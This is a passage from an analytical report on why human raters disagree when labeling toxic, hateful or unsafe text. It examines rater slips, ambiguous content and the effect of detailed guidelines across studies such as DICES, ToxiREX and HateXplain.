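Some failed control questions may reflect sincere disagreement. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used 12 control items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier raters had agreed unanimously on all 12, but the new raters gave systematically different answers, so the researchers could not treat every unexpected answer as a mistake. For toxicity, the risk of mistaking disagreement for error is greater if the people who wrote or selected the control questions share a view that some raters reject. A post that five raters from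 similar backgrounds all consider harmless could offend a sixth for good reason.

Rahman and colleagues checked each rater's answers against one another instead of comparing them with other raters' answers. They asked raters whether a tweet contained hateful language, whether it targeted a group, and then whether it was hate speech overall. The last answer was consistent with the first two for 94.5% of tweets, and they discarded the remaining 274. They call this self-consistency, but it covers only one sitting and doesn't show that a rater would give the same answers next week. It can also penalize raters who reject the researchers' definition, such as those who considered pornographic tweets hateful.

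Keeping every label isn't a good solution either. Kraus and Kroll argue that even highly subjective tasks contain noise from fatigue, inattention and unclear rules, so researchers can't treat all disagreement as meaningful. A cautious approach is to report results with and without the raters a filter excludes. If the excluded raters mostly belong to one group, or all object to the same kind of content, the filter may be removing opinions rather than noise.

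### Many questions, many slips

Under the DICES rule, a single "yes" makes a reply unsafe, so small errors add up. A rater with an independent 2% chance of wrongly clicking "yes" on each of the 16 questions would mark $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or about 28%, of safe conversations unsafe. Two such raters would give different labels to about 40% of safe conversations, even if they had identical opinions.

Missing a deserved "yes" matters much less. If a reply deserves a "yes" on one question, it ends up labeled "safe" only if the rater misses that "yes" and gives no false "yes" on the other 15 questions. With a 2% chance of each kind of slip, this happens only 1.5% of the time. The rule therefore makes random mistakes look like caution, and careless raters would make the chatbot seem more dangerous than careful raters would.

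By a rough estimate, raters probably made such slips on well under 2% of questions, at least if the slips were independent. About 33% of the labels from the 104 raters were "unsafe". A 2% slip rate would have produced 28% even if every conversation had been safe, and Google's experts considered half of them unsafe. The slips may not have been independent, since a rater who loses concentration may click several wrong answers on the same conversation, which spoils only one label. Each rater answered about 5,600 safety questions, and Kraus and Kroll warn that long and complex tasks cause fatigue, which leads to mistakes.

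Slips also can't explain the most puzzling DICES ratings. The advice to drink tea was called unsafe by 63% of raters. For that to happen by accident, raters would have had to slip on about 6% of questions. At that rate, at least 63% of the labels for every other safe conversation would have been "unsafe" too. Most people who objected to the tea must have meant it, or have understood the question in a way that made tea a risk.

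### Borderline items make raters inconsistent

A careful rater can still contradict himself when a reply is close to his border between safe and unsafe. Suppose his impression of how harmful a reply is varies a little from day to day, and he calls the reply unsafe whenever that impression is above a certain threshold. If his average impression is two standard deviations above the threshold, his judgments on two different days will differ 4% of the time. If it is half a standard deviation above, they will differ 43% of the time, even though he is just as attentive.

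The repeat ratings are consistent with this. In the 2023 study, people disagreed more with each other about texts on which they contradicted themselves more often. The correlation between self-agreement and agreement with others was 0.62. Some of this correlation is automatic, because inconsistency in each person's ratings adds to the disagreement between people. But the correlation would have been weaker if many texts had divided people with firm and opposite opinions, because people would have disagreed about those texts while rating them consistently.

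*Consistency is Key* proposes sorting items by whether raters agree with each other and whether they repeat their own labels. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also change their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. Of the 50 offensive tweets, 18% were in the first group and 30% in the second. Another 38% had high agreement of both kinds, and for the remaining 14%, raters agreed with each other but did not consistently repeat their own labels.

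To test the idea, two researchers read the items and marked them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to the measured agreement. The sorting may not work, but the test was weak. The two researchers' agreement score on the offensive tweets was only 0.26. Each tweet's self-consistency was also estimated from just 16 people, with a typical error of about 11 percentage points, so chance may have put many tweets in the wrong group.

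Some of the disagreement counted in the table's 71% and 81% comes from slips, and some from texts that leave an attentive person undecided, so careful raters would avoid only part of it. If one study counts borderline texts as ambiguous content and another counts wavering answers as rater noise, they may be describing the same disagreements, so their percentages can't be added.

### What more raters can and cannot fix

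Random slips mostly cancel out in a large group. In the 2023 study, the majority label of the 22 raters was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of texts, compared with 74.5% for a single rater's label. Where the majority label changed, the raters were presumably almost evenly split, so a few changed votes were enough.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which disagreement on an item usually stayed about the same even with many ratings. We should expect this if a group is really divided, because extra raters measure the split more precisely without narrowing it.

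The majority label also depends on who the raters are. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes how two sentences containing the same phrase can get opposite majority labels because different people rated them. With three or five raters per sentence, chance alone will often produce such a mismatch, and drawing more raters at random from a single pool would make it less common. But if the two sentences go to pools with different standards, adding raters will make the mismatch more consistent.

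The hateful texts in the 2023 study already had labels from two other raters, who had reportedly agreed almost perfectly with each other. The majority label from the 22 new raters matched those labels on only 71.7% of texts (kappa 0.44), but it matched the same group's earlier majority label on 88.4% (kappa 0.77). Random slips by the 22 raters therefore can't account for most of the mismatch with the original labels. Translation also explains little of it, because the match was still only 74.0% for the English texts. The original pair may have had different instructions or background knowledge as well as different opinions.

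## How much comes from ambiguous content and unclear instructions?

Existing studies don't show how much of the disagreement over toxic or harmful text comes from ambiguous content or from unclear instructions. Instructions do matter, since a detailed rule cut disagreement between raters by about three quarters in one experiment. But a detailed rule also requires raters to set aside their own values, so clearer wording may not explain the whole reduction.

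### Two problems that look alike

*Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) collected readers' comments on Maltese news stories. Under a story about a Nigerian rape victim who wanted to bring one of her children to Malta, one reader urged the authorities to "allow this woman to unite with her daughter in Nigeria". The comment is ambiguous because it could mean that Malta should let the daughter in or that it should send the mother back. A longer definition of hate speech wouldn't help a rater choose between these meanings, because the rater doesn't know which one the writer intended.

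Another reader complained that Malta "has not got the room to keep receiving these people". The meaning is fairly plain, but raters could disagree about whether a complaint about space counts as hate speech. If the instructions don't cover this, they are unclear, and adding a sentence or two could settle the matter. Raters might also disagree because some find the complaint much more hostile than others do, which would be a difference in values, but their labels would look the same in both cases.

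Sentences written to be clear, such as those in HateCheck, avoid the problems of both ambiguous content and unclear instructions. Raters' near-perfect agreement on them therefore doesn't show which problem causes more disagreement about real posts.

One way to find out is to read the disputed texts and assign a cause to each. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) used four causes for disagreement over offensive language: careless labeling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement. But these causes are properties of the text, so a post can count as subjective because its topic is divisive, even if two raters disagreed about it because one clicked the wrong button.

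### Raters who reviewed their own disagreements

The raters may know more about why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX*, three raters labeled each Reddit comment after reading the thread around it. They first said whether the comment might be toxic. If so, and if the problem went beyond rude words, they wrote its main toxic implication and answered detailed questions, such as whom the implication was about and whether it described the past, present or future.

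The raters of the English comments, all experts, later reviewed some of their disagreements while seeing one another's answers. They corrected their mistakes and sorted the other disagreements into three main groups: compatible, where all the answers were correct; subjective, where the raters had read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid; and those they could not resolve in either way. Majority votes and discussions decided the final category.

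The table shows the results for four of the questions and for all the questions combined. A comment that fits several categories appears in the rightmost one.

| Question | Same answer | Error | Compatible | Subjective | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom is the implication about? | 68% | 6% | 11% | 13% | 2% |
| Is it positive, neutral or negative? | 55% | 21% | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Is it about a situation, a quality or behavior? | 38% | 11% | 23% | 15% | 13% |
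| Past, present or future? | 34% | 4% | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| All questions combined | 4% | 6% | 32% | 36% | 22% |

Errors alone accounted for 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. These percentages include comments on which everyone agreed, so they understate the role of errors in disagreements. Errors accounted for almost half of the disagreements about whether an implication was positive, neutral or negative. Across all the questions, their share of disagreements ranged from about 4% to 100%, although the 100% comes from only four comments. For all questions combined, another 15% of comments contained both errors and compatible answers, so errors played a part in at least 21% of comments.

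Many of the compatible answers differed only in detail. For example, one comment criticized the Belgian police for their treatment of protesters. Two raters recorded that the police had behaved badly, and the third recorded that they had behaved badly compared with the protesters. Any disagreement here comes more from the form the raters filled in than from the comment.

The raters mostly used the "subjective" label when they had understood a comment differently, although the word suggests a difference in values. In one example, a commenter accused unnamed people of lying badly and called it "a terrible look for Israel". One rater thought the target was Israel's supporters, and the other two thought it was Israel. They didn't necessarily disagree about how harmful the comment was. This report classes such disagreement as ambiguous content.

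The raters' explanations may not be reliable either. A rater who sees that two colleagues agreed on a different answer may admit a mistake too quickly, or may defend a slip as a reasonable reading. A second review by people who couldn't see who gave which answer would have been a useful check.

The biggest limitation is that the analysis covers only 47 of the 499 English comments, and all three raters had already agreed that each of the 47 had a toxic implication. The percentages therefore describe disagreements about what the implication was, not about whether a comment was toxic. On the toxicity question, kappa for the English comments was 0.35, and raters considered roughly two in five comments potentially toxic. By a rough calculation, the three raters split on nearly half of the comments, and the analysis doesn't explain any of those splits.

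### The same words, different labels

In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. The highlights are evidence of what raters noticed, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses them to test whether raters disagreed because some had misread the post.

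They looked at posts that some raters had labeled hate speech and others offensive, with no votes for "normal". For each pair of raters, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. If one rater highlighted four words and the other highlighted three of them, the overlap would be 0.75. The average overlap was 0.586 for raters who chose different labels and 0.568 for raters who chose the same label, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.770). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

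This is evidence that careless reading isn't the main cause of disagreement. Raters who skimmed the post or missed its point should often have highlighted different words. If two people highlight the same insult, and one calls it hateful while the other calls it only offensive, they probably noticed the same thing but disagreed about what counts as hateful.

However, the highlights don't show why the two raters chose different labels. They may have different values, or the instructions may not have explained how to distinguish hate from offense. A rater may also have been undecided about a borderline post. Clicking the wrong final label could leave the highlighted words unchanged. A rater who skimmed the post might still highlight a slur, because slurs are hard to miss.

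Muhumuza and colleagues also point out that raters split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, compared with the roughly 18% expected if they had assigned the three labels at random in about the same proportions. But undecided raters would produce a similar pattern, because they would usually waver between neighboring labels. Most of the disputed posts had at least one vote for "normal", so the border between hateful and offensive is only part of the problem.

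The researchers acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise. Looking at each rater's labels across many posts would help. If certain people repeatedly chose "hate speech" when others chose "offensive", momentary slips would be an unlikely explanation. They trained a model with a separate component for each of 106 raters, but averaged the components' predictions before scoring them, so the scores don't show how stable each person's threshold was.

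### Working out a rater's rules from the labels

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such patterns in DICES-350, where every rater labeled the same 350 conversations. Their method, Annotator Policy Models, looks for a short set of rules that reproduces one person's labels.

The researchers first used language models to list features that a conversation might contain, such as false claims or a follow-up question from the chatbot. Another language model marked the features present in each conversation. A program then searched for combinations of features that predicted when a rater would say "unsafe". A rater's rules might be that a conversation is unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject, or if it contains a threat. Any conversation that matches no rule counts as safe.

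The researchers also derived rules from the labels of Google's safety experts. If a rule appeared in a rater's set but not in the experts', the researchers looked at the conversations it covered and sorted what they found by possible cause: operational failure, policy ambiguity or value pluralism. An operational failure means that the rater misunderstood the task or carried it out wrongly. Policy ambiguity roughly matches unclear instructions, and value pluralism roughly matches value differences.

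Three patterns stood out. Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful and the chatbot had answered safely, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues consider this an operational failure. Checking whether raters agree with their own earlier ratings wouldn't reveal it in someone who made the same mistake every time. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute the last two patterns to unclear instructions, because the policy didn't say whether such replies were acceptable.

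These explanations are plausible, but the same label can fit all of them. Suppose a user makes a racist remark, the chatbot changes the subject, and a rater says "unsafe". The rater may have judged the user's remark by mistake, or may have judged the reply, as instructed, and considered it wrong to let the remark pass. In the second case, it isn't clear whether a better rule would have changed the rater's mind or only the label. Oesterling and colleagues write that their models show what raters disagree on, "but not why".

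The experts don't seem to have followed a simple rule about deflection either. They called the chatbot's evasive answer to the question about "scrawny" Asian people unsafe, while most of the crowd called it safe. This supports the idea that the instructions left room for interpretation, but it also makes the expert labels less reliable for identifying other people's mistakes.

The method's published accuracy of 71% to 91% was measured on two other datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, not on the individual DICES raters. Accuracy was 71% to 83% for predicting labels given by five language models, and 76% to 91% for predicting the labels supplied with the datasets. When most replies are safe, accuracy can be high even if the method misses many unsafe ones. On WildGuardMix, the rules found only 48% to 62% of the replies labeled unsafe.

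The method passed a test with a known answer. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. Human raters are harder to model, since their standards may be less consistent and each of them supplied only 350 labels. The researchers also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Google had removed for low-quality work, so rules inferred from careless clicking could be mistaken for an unusual opinion.

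Some of the rules make little sense as explanations. The researchers also derived rules for demographic groups, and one rule for college-educated raters covered the conversation in which the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. The rule classified the conversation as unsafe because of false claims, coordinated misinformation and a refusal to answer, none of which seems to describe advice to drink tea. It predicted the group's label but probably didn't capture the raters' reasons.

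The results are therefore most useful as a list of questions to ask the raters. The researchers don't give a percentage for each cause or report how many raters showed each of the three patterns.

### Texts that also divide language models

If a text is ambiguous, different kinds of readers should disagree about it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text was about taxes or used moral language. For each study, 13 language models and the three researchers labeled the same 100 texts. All followed the same written instructions, and the researchers didn't discuss difficult cases.

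Disagreement among the models was measured as

$$\text{disagreement} = 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of models that answered "yes". This is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen models disagree. The researchers divided the studies into two groups of seven according to how well the three people had agreed.

| Studies | All three people agreed | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
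| Lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models were about three times as likely to disagree on texts that had divided the three researchers. The same texts tended to divide 165 crowd workers, who labeled 20 texts from each study. If the researchers had disagreed only because of random clicks, their disagreements would not have predicted which texts divided anyone else. Something about the texts or the instructions must explain part of the disagreement.

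Models may disagree with each other about the same texts that divide people because those texts are ambiguous, but there are other possible explanations. Some texts may have a correct answer that is hard to find, perhaps because it depends on background knowledge. Weaker models would then make more mistakes on the texts that people also found difficult. The instructions may not have covered certain cases, so every reader had to guess. Models may also have learned people's differing views from what people write, so a text could divide models for the same reason that it divides people with different values.

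The models also agreed fairly often on the disputed texts. A disagreement of 0.25 is about what an 11-to-2 split among the 13 models would give. If most of these texts had been completely open to interpretation, the models would have been more evenly divided. Agreement among models doesn't prove that a text is clear, though, because they may all have learned the same tendency.

None of the questions was about toxicity, so the result may not carry over to harmful text. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons. Models therefore disagree about safety too, but they may not disagree about the same replies as people do.

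### What detailed instructions achieve

If unclear instructions cause disagreement, better instructions should reduce it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had them all judge the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group received detailed guidelines and decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

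| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help raters agree, much as Twitter's definition hadn't consistently helped people judging German tweets about refugees. The group with the short definition also disagreed about much the same tweets as the group that gave its own opinions. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views.

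Detailed guidelines reduced disagreement between pairs of raters from 26.1% of tweets, when raters gave their own opinions, to 6.3%. Kappa was also higher with the guidelines, and a change in how often raters used each label can't explain the increase. The rarer label's share of ratings, calculated from the published scores, was about 20% when raters gave their own opinions and 17% when they followed the guidelines.

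The low disagreement in the second group also limits how inconsistent its raters can have been, because by the equation for repeat ratings, raters can't contradict themselves more often, on average, than they disagree with each other. With the guidelines, they would have changed at most about 6% of their labels if they had judged the tweets afresh. In the 2023 study of hateful texts, raters who had a short definition and room for their own opinions changed 25.5%. The people and texts were different, so the gap may not be entirely due to the instructions. But it suggests that much of what looks like rater noise is hesitation about where to draw the line, which a clearer rule can reduce.

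Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar improvement on one of their 14 tasks, which asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, lists of what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When the same three people labeled the texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. If the share of "yes" answers stayed about the same, their disagreement fell from 36% to about 18%.

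This result is less relevant to harmful text, but its cause is easier to infer. People are unlikely to have strong moral views about what counts as domestic politics, so the improvement probably comes mostly from clearer instructions. But the three raters had written the new instructions and already knew the texts, so new raters might have improved less. Two of the smaller language models did worse with the new instructions, so longer instructions don't always help.

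### Breaking the question into smaller ones

A project can also avoid asking raters whether something is hate speech. Assimakopoulos and colleagues tried this in a pilot study for MaNeCo, a collection of Maltese newspaper comments. Two groups of 12 people, mostly academics and students, judged 15 comments. The first group read the definition in Malta's Criminal Code and said whether each comment was hate speech.

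The second group answered a series of simpler questions. They were asked whether the writer's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whether the target was a person or a group, which group it was, and whether the writer used an insult, a stereotype, a suggestion or a threat. The researchers then converted the answers to yes or no, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority, and contained a suggestion or a threat.

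Raw agreement rose from 76.8% in the first group to 84.6% in the second. The paper reports that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69 and Randolph's from 0.48 to 0.58, but it seems to have swapped the two measures. With two possible answers, Fleiss' kappa can't be higher than Randolph's for the same ratings, and Randolph's formula applied to the raw agreement gives 0.54 and 0.69. So Fleiss' kappa probably rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

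This is weak evidence because the study used only 15 comments. If 12 raters are evenly split on a comment, 45% of the possible pairs agree. Moving one comment from an even split to full agreement raises the average by 3.6 percentage points, so slightly more than two such comments could produce the whole increase. Differences between the two groups of people, rather than the questions, could also explain some or all of the increase.

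Raters in the second group agreed fairly well about the writer's attitude and target, but much less about how the writer had expressed that attitude. Converting their answers to yes or no hid some of this disagreement. If one rater saw an insult and another saw a stereotype, both answers became "not hate speech".

The researchers had also decided in advance that an insult to a minority doesn't count as hate speech without a suggestion or a threat. A rater in the first group could still call such a comment hate speech if the legal definition seemed to allow it. Judging by the corrected scores, the first group called about a third of the comments hate speech, and the second about a quarter. The simpler questions may have helped people read more carefully, but some of the higher agreement may come from the researchers' stricter definition.

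In informal discussions afterwards, some raters said they had still been tempted to call a comment negative because they disagreed with it. Smaller questions therefore don't entirely keep raters' values out of their answers, and they can't supply missing information about what a writer meant.

### When a clearer rule settles a value question

Suppose 20 people judge a post in which a gay man jokingly uses a homophobic slur about himself. They all know he is gay and joking. Twelve call the post hateful because they think the word does harm no matter who uses it, and eight see nothing wrong with it. Only 49% of the pairs of raters agree.

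The project then adds a rule that every slur counts as hateful, regardless of who uses it. If all 20 raters follow the rule, agreement rises to 100%. But the eight who changed their labels had not made a mistake, and they may still think the post is harmless. They are now applying the rule writer's judgment instead of their own. A rule that allowed people to use slurs about themselves would also produce 100% agreement, but on the opposite label.

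A clearer rule can also resolve real confusion. Raters may all want to follow a platform's policy but not know whether it covers a newspaper quoting a slur. Agreement rises whether the rule clears up this kind of confusion or overrules some of the raters, so we can't tell from the score which happened.

This is why Röttger and colleagues recommend deciding before labeling begins whether to collect opinions or enforce a rule. A company that wants to apply its own policy can treat a disagreement as a sign that a rater made a mistake or that the policy has a gap. A researcher who wants to know what the public considers hateful would lose that information by making everyone follow the same rule. Many datasets use a short definition that neither invites raters' opinions nor tells them how to decide difficult cases.

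Even a very detailed policy can't cover every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages, but Röttger and colleagues expect any set of guidelines to leave gaps that raters have to fill with their own judgment.

The drop in disagreement from 26.1% to 6.3% therefore doesn't show how much disagreement came from unclear instructions. Röttger and colleagues had one group give their opinions and another apply the guidelines, so we don't know how many raters would have followed a rule they disagreed with. A future study could ask each person for both an opinion and a rule-based label on the same posts, before and after reading the guidelines. If people's opinions also moved closer together, the guidelines would probably have cleared up a misunderstanding. If only the rule-based labels matched, most of the disagreement in opinion would remain.
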